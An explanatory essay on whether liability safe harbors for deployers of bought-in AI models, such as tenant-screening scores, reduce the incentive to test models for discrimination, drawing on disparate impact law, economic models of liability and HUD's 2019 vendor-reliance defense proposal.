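# Liability safe harbors for AI deployers and whether they reward opacity upstream

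## Who answers for a decision made with a bought-in model

A liability safe harbor for AI deployers protects an organization from liability for decisions it makes with another company's model, if it meets stated conditions. The deployer is the organization, such as a landlord, lender or employer, that uses the model to make or support decisions about people. The developer builds or supplies the model, and is also called the vendor when it sells to the deployer. Some laws already contain such safe harbors, and legislators and regulators have proposed others, mainly for housing, hiring and credit. If a deployer escapes liability by relying properly on the developer, and the injured person cannot hold the developer liable either, nobody may have much reason to find out how the model behaves.

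In a typical case, a landlord buys a score on a rental applicant from a screening company and turns her down because the score is below the cutoff. If she asks why, the landlord can give her the number and the cutoff, but does not know which items in her record lowered the score, how much each counted, or whether the screening company ever checked how the score treats different groups. Job applicants face the same problem. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, warned that AI systems can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. She formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces the law against discrimination at work.

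### What each party knows

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes how knowledge of a model is split along the supply chain. The developer knows the model's limitations and has seen some of the ways it fails, but does not know how customers will use it. The deployer understands the use best, but may never hear about weaknesses found earlier in the chain. Between them are companies that adapt a general model to a particular trade. The developer's end of the chain is "upstream". *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) calls a company upstream of another if its inputs materially enable the other's AI work, so the same screening company can be upstream of the landlord and downstream of the firm that sells it data.

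The applicant doesn't know how the model was designed or how it was used, and may not even know that a model played a part. *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, points out that people with a good claim in theory may never bring it, because it is hard for them to prove, or even suspect, that an AI system harmed them.

Reed and colleagues conclude that no single party has a complete picture, and that putting the whole burden on one party makes it liable for things outside its knowledge and control. This is probably the best argument for protecting deployers, but it is weaker for a landlord than it first looks, because the landlord chose the product, could have asked for test results before buying it, and holds the records of who applied and who got in. Reed and colleagues would also keep the deployer primarily responsible,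 and add responsibility for the other parties according to what each contributed, knew and could have prevented.

### Why the model is opaque, and what would help

Opacity here means a lack of usable information about a model. It has at least three causes, and they call for different cures.

One obstacle to explaining a decision is the model's complexity. A model may combine so many inputs in so many ways that its own engineers cannot explain a given score. A large language model will produce a plausible explanation if asked, but, as Reed and colleagues note, that explanation has no necessary connection with the truth.

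Another source of opacity is trade secrecy, where someone has the information but withholds it for commercial reasons. A contract, statute or court order can require them to disclose it.

If the screening company never compared its scores across groups, a disclosure rule will not help, because there is nothing to disclose. The remedy is to run the test, but the developer may not be able to do it alone, because some risks arise only when several companies' components interact and so appear only once the deployer uses the system.

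An older classification, Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016), also includes secrecy and the inherent difficulty of machine learning, but lists technical illiteracy in place of the absence of testing. Illiteracy matters less for liability, since a landlord can hire someone who reads technical reports. The causes of opacity are hard to separate in practice because they look alike from outside. A vendor that answers "that's proprietary" may be holding back a bad test result, a good one, or the fact that it never ran a test.

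Audits and interpretability are both often proposed as remedies, and people often treat them as one. An audit is a systematic test of a model's behavior or effects, by its owner, its user or an outsider. Interpretability is the degree to which people can establish why a model produced an output. To audit the tenant score, someone takes a few thousand past applications, sorts them by group and compares the results, without needing to examine the model's inner workings. The audit might reveal a far higher rejection rate for one group than another, but it would not show what went wrong in the rejected applicant's case. If the model were interpretable, she might learn that she was rejected because of an eviction record belonging to somebody with the same name, but that explanation, however accurate, would not reveal the pattern across groups.

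A case against Meta shows that bias in a model's results can be addressed without interpretability. According to the *Harvard Law Review*'s *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* (2025), federal prosecutors sued the company in June 2022, alleging that its advertising system showed housing ads for majority-Black zip codes disproportionately to Black users, and ads for majority-white zip codes to white users. Meta agreed to add a second algorithm that rebalances the results until the audience better resembles the people eligible to see the ad. This fix adjusted the outputs without requiring an explanation of why the first algorithm had chosen those users. Legislators seem to like this approach. Of the 75 federal and state bills on AI-enabled discrimination that the article surveyed, over 80 percent regulate outputs, through duties to test, audit, report or adjust.

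### Disparate impact, step by step

Disparate impact law fits such output tests best. It imposes liability for a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification, whatever the intent. The Supreme Court first recognized such liability in an employment case, *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), and in 1991 Congress wrote it into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main US statute on employment discrimination. Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability* traces that history and the doctrine's spread to housing and credit. In the leading housing case, *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act allows such claims, but that a statistical disparity alone is not enough; the plaintiff must point to a policy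 of the defendant that caused it. The California Civil Rights Department (2026) still describes the doctrine as a key tool against unconscious prejudice and disguised hostility, which are hard to prove as intentional discrimination.

Courts generally decide these claims by burden-shifting, a sequence of steps that sets what each side must prove and when. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) sets out three steps for employment cases, and housing cases follow roughly the same order. Suppose the landlord is a large company, and the score approves 600 of 1,000 applicants from one group and 420 of 1,000 from another.

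1. The plaintiff must show that the practice has a disparate impact. The approval rates are 60 and 42 percent, a ratio of 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, which the EEOC has called a "general rule of thumb" for hiring, a ratio below 0.80 counts as evidence of discrimination. Sample size matters as well. With 1,000 people in each group, a gap of 18 percentage points is about eight standard errors, so chance does not explain it; with ten people in each, a similar ratio would prove next to nothing.
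2. The deployer must show that the practice serves a real business need. The landlord might produce figures showing that tenants with low scores fall behind on rent more often.
3. The plaintiff must then prove that there is a less discriminatory alternative, another practice that serves the same purpose with a smaller disparity. She offers a model that predicts missed rent equally well and approves 590 people from the first group and 500 from the second. The ratio is now about 0.85. The groups still fare differently, but the alternative only has to be better than what the landlord uses, and the landlord must be able to adopt it without undue hardship.

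Some scholars doubt that this test can catch much AI discrimination. The *Harvard Law Review* article cites the argument that step two will be easy for deployers, since a model built to predict a legitimate target will nearly always serve a business need, and that step three will be hard, because there may be no human procedure that predicts as well. The second half of that argument assumes that the alternative to a model is a human, but it can be another model. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) starts from the idea that a firm can train many models that predict about equally well and choose the one with the least disparate impact. Critics reply that such a search might never end, because another attempt could always turn up a better model. The paper treats the search as an optimal stopping problem, in which the firm keeps training models as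 long as the expected reduction in disparity justifies another attempt.

Courts and regulators have not settled how good the alternative has to be. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) lists their standards, which range from "equally effective" through "approximately equally effective" to only requiring that the alternative serve the same purpose with less discriminatory effect. The plaintiff's model in the example meets all of them because it predicts exactly as well. If it predicted slightly worse, she would win under the loosest standard but lose under the strictest.

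The landlord and the developer hold different parts of the evidence. Step one mostly requires the landlord's records and some way of telling which group each applicant belongs to. The developer matters here only if several screening methods operate together and the plaintiff has to isolate the effect of the score. At step two the landlord must prove that the score predicts what it should, and unless the landlord has tracked its own tenants for years, that proof is a validation study in the developer's files. Step three depends on the developer most. To show that a different model would predict as well, the plaintiff needs the inputs, the training data and the record of who actually missed rent. Seeing the versions that the developer trained and discarded would also help her greatly. She can propose a lower cutoff or a human review without any of this, but she will struggle to prove that either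 works as well.

The developer's silence can hurt either side, depending on who has the burden of proof. At step two the burden is on the landlord, who may lose without a validation study and so has good reason to demand one before signing the contract. At step three the burden is on the plaintiff, and the missing information protects the landlord. The effect of opacity therefore depends on how much each side must prove. In June 2026 the Justice Department announced an opinion that would make step two easier for defendants and the other steps harder for plaintiffs. Under it an employer need only show that a practice is reasonable, useful or helps serve a valid business purpose, while the plaintiff must prove that the specific practice directly caused the disparity and must name an equally effective alternative. The opinion does not amend Title VII, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes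 EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out, but if courts adopted its reading, upstream opacity would help deployers more than it does now.

### Safe harbors, defenses, presumptions and duties

A rule that protects deployers can take several legal forms, and the form decides who suffers when nobody knows how the model works.

Under a safe harbor, a landlord who meets the stated conditions (buying only from a vendor with a yearly audit, for instance) is protected even if the score turns out to discriminate. Once the landlord has met them, the tenant's evidence about the model no longer matters, so the outcome depends on what the conditions require. NTIA found that few commenters on its AI inquiry discussed safe harbors, and that some of those few doubted that AI companies should have them. One commenter warned of "liability-washing", in which a company commissions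 an outside audit to evade liability.

An affirmative defense uses additional facts to defeat a claim even if the plaintiff has proved her whole case. A deployer sued over a model's decision has to raise the defense and generally has to prove it, so gaps in the evidence count against the deployer. Safe harbors often take this form in court, as can a vendor-reliance defense, which excuses a deployer because a third party designed and controls the model.

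Under a rebuttable presumption, the court assumes a fact until the other side proves otherwise. A statute might presume that a landlord took reasonable care if it kept certain documents. The tenant could still win in principle, but if the developer holds the evidence she needs and she cannot get it, the presumption may protect the landlord about as well as a safe harbor would.

If the duty cannot be delegated, by contrast, the landlord may hire someone to do the screening but remains liable if the screening breaks the law. A landlord with enough bargaining power may get an indemnity from its vendor, which is a contractual promise to cover the landlord's legal losses, but this does not change the tenant's claim against the landlord. Comparative fault, which divides liability by each party's share of responsibility, can affect the tenant directly, because in some legal systems each defendant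 pays only its own share.

Without a special rule, the US default is close to this last arrangement. Using a supplier does not by itself excuse the deployer, because in a disparate-impact case the challenged practice is the landlord's own decision to screen people with the score, whoever wrote the software. Four federal agencies said in a joint statement, which NTIA quotes, that existing law applies to automated systems as it does to other practices. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) note in *Operational Agency* that regulators had also warned employers that they remain liable for discrimination by the algorithmic tools they use. A federal housing regulation provides for both direct liability and vicarious liability, meaning liability for what one's agent does. The law is much less settled on whether the developer is liable too. Mukherjee and Chang call this the "neutral vendor" puzzle, after the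 developer who claims to be a passive toolmaker.

The federal government has withdrawn from much of this field. Executive Order 14281 of April 2025, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, made it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and told all agencies to deprioritize its enforcement. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, and private plaintiffs and states can still sue, but agencies can rewrite federal regulations. Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and Unfair Discrimination Enforcement* lists a January 2026 proposal to remove the disparate-impact framework from the housing rules and a change to the credit rules that took effect in July. The EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. These are probably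 the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule.

States have moved in the opposite direction. Sheppard Mullin's *New Jersey AG Announces Comprehensive Disparate Impact Rules* reports that New Jersey adopted detailed rules in December 2025 covering housing, lending and employment. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance that they will keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections, which the National Fair Housing Alliance welcomed (NFHA, 2026). A company that operates nationally therefore faces little federal pressure to test its models but a real risk of being sued over them. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) describes how the Justice Department's opinion complicates the decision whether to keep testing for bias. An employer that stops testing will have no figures of its own when a private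 plaintiff or a state asks for them.

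## How a defense changes what each firm tries to find out

A firm that considers only its own costs will test a model when it expects testing to save more money than it costs. Avoided liability is a large part of that saving, so a defense against liability can determine whether anyone tests at all. The example below uses hypothetical figures and assumes that each firm cares only about expected cost, which is a possible loss multiplied by its probability.

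### The deployer's choice

A landlord buys a tenant score that has a 20 percent chance of containing an unlawful flaw, such as a disparity that an equally good model would avoid. If the flaw exists and the landlord does not fix it, the expected liability is $1,000,000. An audit costs $50,000 and always finds the flaw. Fixing it costs $100,000.

Without a defense, a landlord that skips the audit has a 20 percent chance of losing $1,000,000, for an expected cost of $200,000. The audit costs $50,000, and a 20 percent chance of paying $100,000 for the fix brings the expected total to $70,000, so the landlord audits. Under an unconditional vendor-reliance defense, skipping the audit costs nothing, so the landlord keeps its $50,000 and never learns whether the score is lawful.

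Making the defense conditional on an audit restores the landlord's reason to do one, because a landlord that skips it faces the $200,000 again. Whether the landlord then fixes the flaw depends on how the condition is worded. If it requires only an audit, the landlord can pay for one, file the report and leave the flaw in place.

| Rule | Cost of ignorance | Cost of auditing | What the landlord does |
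|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | $200,000 | $70,000 | Audits and fixes |
| Unconditional defense | $0 | $50,000 | Stays ignorant |
| Defense for those who audit | $200,000 | $50,000 | Audits, leaves the flaw |
| Defense for those who audit and fix | $200,000 | $70,000 | Audits and fixes |

The landlord will also look for the cheapest audit that qualifies. If the law accepts a $5,000 certificate from someone who never compared the score's results across groups, the landlord will buy that and won't learn whether the results differ.

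A partial defense can also stop the audit. Auditing pays when *p*(*L* − *F*) > *A*, where *p* is the probability of a flaw, *L* the expected liability from leaving it in place, *F* the cost of the fix and *A* the cost of the audit. With the figures above, the audit pays only if *L* exceeds $350,000. If comparative fault leaves the landlord with 30 percent of the loss, *L* falls to $300,000 and the audit no longer pays. Weak enforcement has the same effect. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives a general version of this result, in which deployers check too little whenever they bear only part of the harm. The shortfall is worse because each deployer pays for all of its own checks, but much of the benefit, in shared tools and safety knowledge, goes to others.

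Real landlords may have other reasons to test, such as a dislike of discriminating or a fear of bad press. They also want tenants who pay, but that gives them a reason to look only for flaws that make the score worse at predicting who will pay. A score can predict payment well and still have an avoidable disparity, and the landlord loses little or nothing from that disparity unless somebody sues.

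### The vendor's choice

Often the landlord can't run a good audit itself, because the vendor has the data. Suppose the vendor offers to sell it a credible test result. The landlord would then pay for a fix only if one were needed, which would cut its expected cost from $200,000 to $20,000. It would therefore pay up to $180,000 for the result, or up to $50,000 if it could run an equally good audit itself. A landlord with an unconditional defense would pay nothing, so the defense also removes the vendor's market for evidence about its own product.

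If injured tenants can sue the vendor, however, it has more reason than anyone else to test. With 100 such customers, its expected liability is $20 million. One test and one fix serve all of them, at an expected cost of $70,000, and the vendor would still run a serious test across all 100 if it cost $5 million. If the 100 landlords each audited and fixed their own copy, they would expect to spend $7 million in total. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development made a related efficiency argument when it proposed a vendor-reliance defense in 2019.

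The same defense can lead to more testing or none, depending on whether liability moves to the vendor or disappears. It disappears if the statute behind the claim covers only landlords, or if a court accepts that the vendor is a neutral toolmaker. Moving all liability to the vendor can still leave some flaws undetected, because they come from how the landlord uses the score. A cutoff of 650 may be justified for one building but exclude people needlessly in another. The vendor may never see those results, and a fully protected landlord has no reason to look at them.

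### When a test result becomes evidence

In practice, a plaintiff can ask for an audit report, which gives a deployer with no defense a reason to avoid writing one. The calculation so far leaves this out and treats knowledge of a flaw as something that can only help.

Suppose the landlord can fix only half of the flaws that an audit might find, and keeps using the score either way. The audit now costs $50,000, plus a 10 percent chance of paying $100,000 for a fix and a 10 percent chance of being left with a known flaw. If a known flaw costs the same $1,000,000 as an unknown one, the expected total is $160,000 and the audit is still worthwhile. But a known flaw will probably cost more, because the plaintiff no longer has to pay an expert to discover the disparity, and she can argue that a landlord who read the report and kept using the score was discriminating on purpose. If a known flaw costs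 more than $1.4 million, which is only 40 percent more than an unknown one, skipping the audit is cheaper.

Some evidence from cyber insurance suggests that firms reason like this. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that companies and insurers trying to limit liability sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers, and bury forensic findings that could become evidence of negligence. AI would probably be no different. Some employers put their bias tests under legal privilege for the same reason, and US lending law makes certain self-tests privileged.

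This is a better argument for protecting deployers than the claim that they can't understand what they bought, but it supports a narrower protection. It justifies shielding a firm that looks for flaws and acts on what it finds, but not shielding a firm because it trusted its supplier. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* also warns against granting blanket immunity in exchange for certification against a standard.

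A landlord has much less reason to fear the evidence an audit might produce if it can drop the score. If switching to another score costs $300,000, the landlord would rather switch than keep a known flaw that it can't fix, and the audit costs $90,000 in all, however expensive a known flaw might be in court. The deterrent is therefore strongest for a landlord with a long contract or only one possible supplier. Dropping the score doesn't undo earlier rejections, so an audit in the third year of use can document three years of unlawful decisions, a risk the landlord avoids by auditing before the first decision.

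### What economists have shown, and what they assume

The standard starting point is Steven Shavell's 1992 article on liability and the incentive to obtain information about risk. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) summarizes its result. Under strict liability, where a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, firms acquire the right amount of information and take the right amount of care. Under negligence, where a firm pays only if it fell below a standard of care, the outcome depends on whether that standard covers only how carefully the firm acted or also whether it informed itself first.

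Disparate impact law is closer to strict liability in one respect, since good intentions and careful purchasing are no excuse. A conditional safe harbor moves it toward negligence, because a deployer that meets its conditions pays nothing. Shavell's result suggests that how those conditions are drafted matters most, especially whether they require the deployer to find anything out.

Bajtelsmit and Thistle add insurance to the analysis. A firm that hasn't investigated can insure against both the accident and being a bad risk. A firm that investigates may learn that it is a bad risk, and it is then too late to insure against that. Cautious firms may therefore prefer not to have the information, even though it is free in this analysis. Bajtelsmit and Thistle also assume that courts make no mistakes and can observe how careful the injurer was, which is optimistic when a court must judge how a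 landlord chose and supervised a secret score. Insurers can raise premiums after a bad year, so some of the incentive survives.

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) shows that requiring firms to publish their test results can lead them to test less. In its model, a seller can pay to learn how much harm its product does. When disclosure is voluntary, sellers publish good results and withhold bad ones. Buyers are only partly suspicious of a silent seller, because it may never have tested. A vendor that answers "that's proprietary" benefits from the same ambiguity. Mandatory disclosure forces sellers to publish bad results too, which makes testing less attractive, so fewer of them test. Buyers know more about the products that are tested, but fewer products are tested, so society may be better or worse off.

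If sellers are strictly liable, buyers expect compensation for any harm and don't care about the test results, so the disclosure rule makes no difference. The seller still wants to know the results because its own costs depend on them. Under negligence, every firm meets the standard of care and nobody pays, so the incentive to learn is essentially what it would be with no liability. A safe harbor that every deployer meets would probably have a similar effect on the incentive to learn about anything its conditions leave out.

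In Polinsky and Shavell's analysis, the buyers are also the people whom the product may harm. Tenant screening is different because the landlord buys the score and the applicant suffers if it is wrong. Test results therefore affect the landlord's willingness to buy mostly through its own liability. If the landlord has an unconditional defense and nobody can sue the vendor, test results have little effect on sales, and testing is worth little to either firm whatever the disclosure rule.

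Polinsky and Shavell note that disclosure would be clearly desirable if the government could perfectly regulate what firms find out. But actual testing rules are narrow. US bicycle makers, for example, have to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. If an AI law requires an audit, firms will likewise have to do only the audit it describes.

### Splitting liability between developer and user

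The more recent *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) deals with AI directly and models two firms. One is a developer that sells an AI tool, and the other is a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, who buys it. The professional can check the tool's answers at some cost before acting on them. A wrong answer may injure a third party. The developer can spend money to make the tool more accurate, but the professional cannot see whether it has.

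If the professional is liable, she checks as much as she should, but the developer invests nothing because customers won't pay extra for accuracy they can't observe. If the developer is liable, it invests, but less than is ideal. The professional then usually checks too little, though she may check too much if she fears for her reputation. If nobody is liable, the professional is careless and the developer doesn't invest.

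De Chiara and colleagues also examine a rule very close to a conditional safe harbor, under which liability moves to the developer if the professional has checked the tool's answer. This leads to more checking than either simpler rule, but some of it doesn't change what the professional does. A professional with little reputation to lose may check, discover that the tool is unreliable and go ahead anyway if a court can verify that she checked but not what she found. The rule can also remove the developer's reason to improve the tool, because once the tool is accurate enough that professionals stop checking, the developer is never liable.

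Better checking by professionals can weaken the developer's incentive to improve the tool. If professionals catch 80 percent of the tool's errors, the developer's gain from each improvement in accuracy falls by 80 percent. Splitting liability, as comparative fault does, gives each party a weaker incentive than full liability would. Raising the professional's share improves checking but reduces the developer's investment in accuracy. De Chiara and colleagues find that putting liability on the professional can be best only when checking is worth its cost and the tool is moderately accurate to begin with. For very accurate tools, they favor developer liability.

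All of this depends on the developer's investment being invisible. De Chiara and colleagues show that if customers could observe accuracy, making only the professional liable would produce the right levels of both investment and checking. In their analysis, opacity therefore prevents deployer liability from influencing the developer's investment.

Luan, Singh and Dai (2026), in *AI Model Design and Physician Liability*, reach a compatible result about discrimination. They start from a 2024 federal rule that bars federally funded healthcare providers from discriminating through clinical algorithms. In their model, an AI firm decides how accurate to make its tool for an advantaged and a disadvantaged group of patients, and accuracy for the disadvantaged group costs more. A physician who follows a wrong recommendation for a disadvantaged patient is liable if the tool is less accurate for that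 group.

When this liability is small, physicians respond by using the tool less for disadvantaged patients. As the liability grows, the firm shifts investment toward those patients, and beyond some point it switches to a design that is equally accurate for both groups. Liability on the user changes the developer's choices here only when it is large enough. Luan and colleagues also warn that simply requiring equal accuracy can hurt both groups, because the firm may lower accuracy a lot for one and raise it only a little for the other.

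The physician in this analysis knows how accurate the tool is for each group, from validation results or experience. A landlord who buys tenant scores often lacks that information. Disparities are also harder for the landlord to detect than hallucinations are for a professional checking for them, because a disparity does not show up in any one applicant's score. The case for deployer liability in these papers is strongest when something such as a disclosure duty or a market for credible audits has already made the developer's quality visible.

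### Can contracts undo the allocation?

Economists' standard objection to this argument is that firms can reassign liability by contract. A liable landlord can demand an indemnity or a lower price from the vendor, and a liable vendor can charge more. Ignorance costs the two of them $200,000 per landlord whichever is liable, so they should agree that whoever can test most cheaply will do it, and share the saving.

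Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, offers some formal support for the contract argument. One company supplies a language model to several competing firms, which bear all the costs of safety failures. The supplier still invests in safety because a safer model lets it negotiate higher fees, although it may invest too little since it doesn't capture the full benefit. When Tsoy makes the supplier liable instead, its fees go up and its investment stays the same. But Tsoy assumes that customers know how much the supplier has invested when they negotiate. In De Chiara and colleagues' analysis, customers don't know this, and a supplier with no liability invests nothing. The contract argument therefore works best when the supplier's safety investment isn't opaque to its customers.

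Bargaining also requires a liability to reassign. If the landlord has an unconditional defense and the vendor can't be sued, they have no $200,000 to bargain over. The tenant gains little either way because the injured person is not a party to the contract, as Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) point out in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*.

Evidence on actual AI contracts is thin. *AI Vendor Liability Squeeze* (Loring and Sevener, 2025) cites an unnamed study in which 88 percent of AI vendors capped their liability, often at the monthly subscription fee, and only 17 percent warranted compliance with regulations. Loring and Sevener, who advise businesses on such contracts, add that vendors routinely require customers to indemnify them, including for discriminatory outcomes, and often limit customers' right to audit.

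A low cap can stop the vendor from testing. Suppose tenants can't sue the vendor directly, each of its 100 landlords pays $2,000 a month, and the cap is one month's fee. A flaw then costs the vendor at most $200,000. If the chance of that loss is 20 percent, the expected loss is $40,000, less than the $70,000 the vendor would expect to spend on testing and fixing. With a cap of one year's fees, the expected loss would be $480,000, and the vendor would test. If tenants can sue the vendor directly, the cap doesn't bind them, but an indemnity from the landlords can pass the cost back to the landlords.

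Customers may pay less in exchange for liability caps, as a defender of the contract argument could say. This explanation is less plausible for a contract that also restricts audits, since two firms trying to reduce their joint losses would not normally give the risk to one of them and then stop it from checking. Trade secrecy may explain some of these restrictions, but bargaining power probably explains more, because a landlord with 40 apartments has to accept the vendor's standard terms or go without. Large customers may get better terms, and vendors sometimes accept risk voluntarily. De Chiara and colleagues mention Microsoft's 2023 promise to protect paying customers against copyright claims over its AI's output, and suggest that such a promise can commit a developer to invest in avoiding the harm. But copyright claims are a different risk from discrimination, and the vendors Loring and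 Sevener describe want their customers to carry the discrimination risk.

Even a generous indemnity covers only what the vendor can pay. A flaw in a shared model affects every customer at once, so in the example the bill would be $100 million. A vendor with $10 million could pay each landlord a tenth of its loss. It would still have reason to test, because it could lose everything it has. A vendor worth $300,000 would not, because a 20 percent chance of losing that much is an expected loss of only $60,000. De Chiara and colleagues assume that both parties can always pay, and accept that regulation in advance may be necessary if they can't.

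Legislatures can also limit what the parties may agree to. Colorado's 2026 statute does this for some indemnities. According to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), the statute divides responsibility in discrimination cases between developers and deployers by relative fault. Without a limit on indemnities, a vendor with enough bargaining power could use one to shift its share back to the landlord.

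## The 2019 US housing proposal to excuse users of third-party models

On August 19, 2019, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which enforces the Fair Housing Act, proposed a vendor-reliance defense much like the unconditional one in the landlord example. It was part of a proposed rewrite of HUD's disparate-impact rule, section 100.500 of title 24 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The defense, in paragraph (c)(2), never took effect. It would have let a landlord, lender or insurer defeat a claim about a model by showing that a recognized outside company was responsible for the model (HUD, 2019).

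In 2016, HUD refused a similar request from insurers, who wanted exemptions or safe harbors from disparate impact liability. HUD answered that defining the exempt practices precisely enough to avoid disputes in each case was practically impossible. By 2019, other commenters were asking for a safe harbor for complicated models, and HUD was revising its rule anyway to fit its reading of the *Inclusive Communities* decision.

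### The three defenses

The 2013 rule then in force followed the usual three steps and put the burden on the defendant at the second. The 2019 draft would have required the plaintiff to plead five elements, including that the practice was arbitrary, artificial and unnecessary to achieve any valid interest. If she blamed a model, the defendant could have answered with any one of three defenses.

The input defense required the defendant to provide the material factors used in the model and show that they did not rely in any material part on substitutes or close proxies for a protected class. The defendant also had to show that the model predicted credit risk or a similar valid objective. The validation defense required a neutral third party to have analyzed the model, made similar findings about proxies and prediction, and found the model empirically derived and statistically sound.

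The vendor-reliance defense had three elements, and the defendant had to show all of them:

1. A recognized third party that determines industry standards produces, maintains or distributes the model.
2. The defendant does not determine the inputs and methods within the model.
3. The defendant uses the model as the third party intends.

None of these elements concerns the model's effects. A landlord could probably have proved the last two with a purchase contract and a user manual. The first is vaguer, and HUD did not include "recognized third party" among its examples of terms it might define.

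A defendant could raise any of the three defenses in a motion to dismiss, before the plaintiff had seen any internal documents. At that stage it could argue only that her complaint failed to state a case, so the vendor-reliance defense would probably have mattered more at summary judgment, when a defendant can introduce outside facts and win without a trial. If the case went to trial, a defendant that proved the defense would still defeat the entire claim.

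The plaintiff could reply that she was challenging the landlord's unusual use or misuse of the model. That might work against a landlord who set the cutoff far above the one the vendor recommended. A landlord who kept the recommended cutoff would win, however large the disparity, because the court would never reach step three. The second element also gave landlords a reason not to seek changes to the model. If a landlord persuaded the vendor to drop an input that hurt a particular group, a court might find that the landlord had determined the inputs and so lost the defense.

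### HUD's reasons

HUD's main reason was that the user of a standard model may not know why the model uses certain factors, or even what they are, and so may be unable to defend the model in court even if a rational explanation exists. This is a real difficulty for a landlord at step two. HUD also compared the defense to another in the same draft, for defendants whose discretion is limited by law. HUD argued that in both situations the defendant's own policy is not the real cause of the disparity.

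The comparison fits some users better than others. A mortgage lender that can sell its loans only if they pass the buyer's underwriting software may have little more choice than a lender obeying a statute. A landlord who picked one score out of several on the market could have picked a vendor that shares its test results.

The argument from lack of access also makes ignorance a ground for protection. If one landlord insists on seeing the factors and the validation study before buying and another asks for nothing, both could use the defense, even though HUD's reason for it applies only to the second. The first has spent time and money on information the defense doesn't require. A vendor's customers would be equally protected whether it disclosed everything or nothing. A narrower solution to the access problem was for courts to order vendors to produce the evidence.

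HUD's other reason was that a plaintiff who wins against one landlord stops only that landlord from using the model, whereas a successful suit against the maker would remove the disparity from the whole industry. This is sensible, but it holds only if the plaintiff can sue the maker. Nothing in the draft required the landlord to bring the vendor into the case or show that the Fair Housing Act covered the vendor, and excusing the user gave plaintiffs no new claim against makers.

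### Who would still have a reason to test

In 2019 it was uncertain whether plaintiffs could sue the makers of third-party models. Rieke, Koepke and Janardan (2019), writing for the technology and civil rights nonprofit Upturn in *Comments to the Department of Housing and Urban Development on Disparate Impact*, warned of an "accountability black hole", because the Fair Housing Act does not clearly cover every model vendor and vendors are likely to treat their models as proprietary. The digital-rights group EFF noted that a federal judge in Connecticut had ruled that year that a tenant-screening company could be liable, but that there was little other case law.

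A plaintiff also has to find out which company to sue. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2019) pointed out that people cannot know which algorithms others are using on them. The plaintiff would presumably learn the vendor's name when the landlord raised the defense, possibly after the deadline for suing the vendor had passed. The vendor could then claim that the model was a trade secret. EFF expected that plaintiffs' lawyers would at best see the model under a nondisclosure order, which would keep its flaws from the public.

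AI Now Institute (2019) and a center on race and inequality at New York University's law school argued that the 2019 housing proposal would make vendors more opaque. They cited a case in which Houston teachers challenged the algorithm that assessed them. The court found that the teachers could hardly understand or contest their scores without access to the system's workings. The proposal would have required housing plaintiffs to plead detailed facts before they had any such access.

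Upturn, EFF and AI Now objected that the defense would discourage users from testing the models they buy. EFF added that users would also stop pressing makers to improve their models, and that the defense would protect a landlord who knew about the disparity. These objections follow from the incentives in the landlord example, but they do not show how much testing would have been lost. Small landlords probably did very little testing under the 2013 rule either.

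Battle, Williamson and Jun (2019), writing for the National Consumer Law Center and two other groups in *Comments to the U.S. Department of Housing and Urban Development*, argued that a safe harbor for industry-standard models would lead lenders to buy those models instead of developing less discriminatory ones. They warned that a flawed standard model could then spread through an entire industry. HUD wanted suits to target model makers because such suits could correct the whole industry at once, but the defense would also have given lenders a reason to use the same model even if it was flawed.

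Upturn argued that liability on users also affects the maker. Rieke and colleagues noted that many prominent vendors, including the credit-scoring company FICO, already indemnified customers such as lenders, because those customers were ultimately responsible for complying with antidiscrimination law. A judgment against a lender could therefore cost its vendor money. If the lender had a complete defense, there would be no judgment to indemnify, and the vendor would lose that reason to test. But Upturn did not say how much of a discrimination judgment these indemnities covered, and the AI contracts that Loring and Sevener describe tend to make the customer bear such losses.

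EPIC suggested requiring anyone who used the vendor-reliance or validation defense to give the plaintiff the model's factors, its logic and the weight of each factor. It also opposed any safe harbor until baseline standards were in place, and wanted independent audits of all such models. Disclosure would have helped if a vendor was keeping useful information secret. It would have helped less if the model was too complex for the weights to explain much, or if nobody had compared its results across groups, so the audits were probably more important than disclosure.

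### Why checking the inputs is not enough

Both the input defense and the validation defense depended on examining the model's inputs for close proxies. EFF objected that inputs can act as a proxy in combination even when none does alone, and used penguins as an example. Many birds are flightless and many live in Antarctica, so neither fact identifies a penguin, but the two together do.

The same can happen with groups of people. Suppose a model uses the answers to two yes-or-no questions, and half of each group answers yes to each question. Everyone in the first group gives the same answer to both questions, while everyone in the second answers yes to one and no to the other. Neither answer alone gives any information about a person's group, but the two together identify it perfectly. A model that rejects everyone whose two answers differ will reject the entire second group, even though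 each input would pass a check for close proxies. Real data is never this neat, but a model with hundreds of inputs has many chances to find weaker combinations like this.

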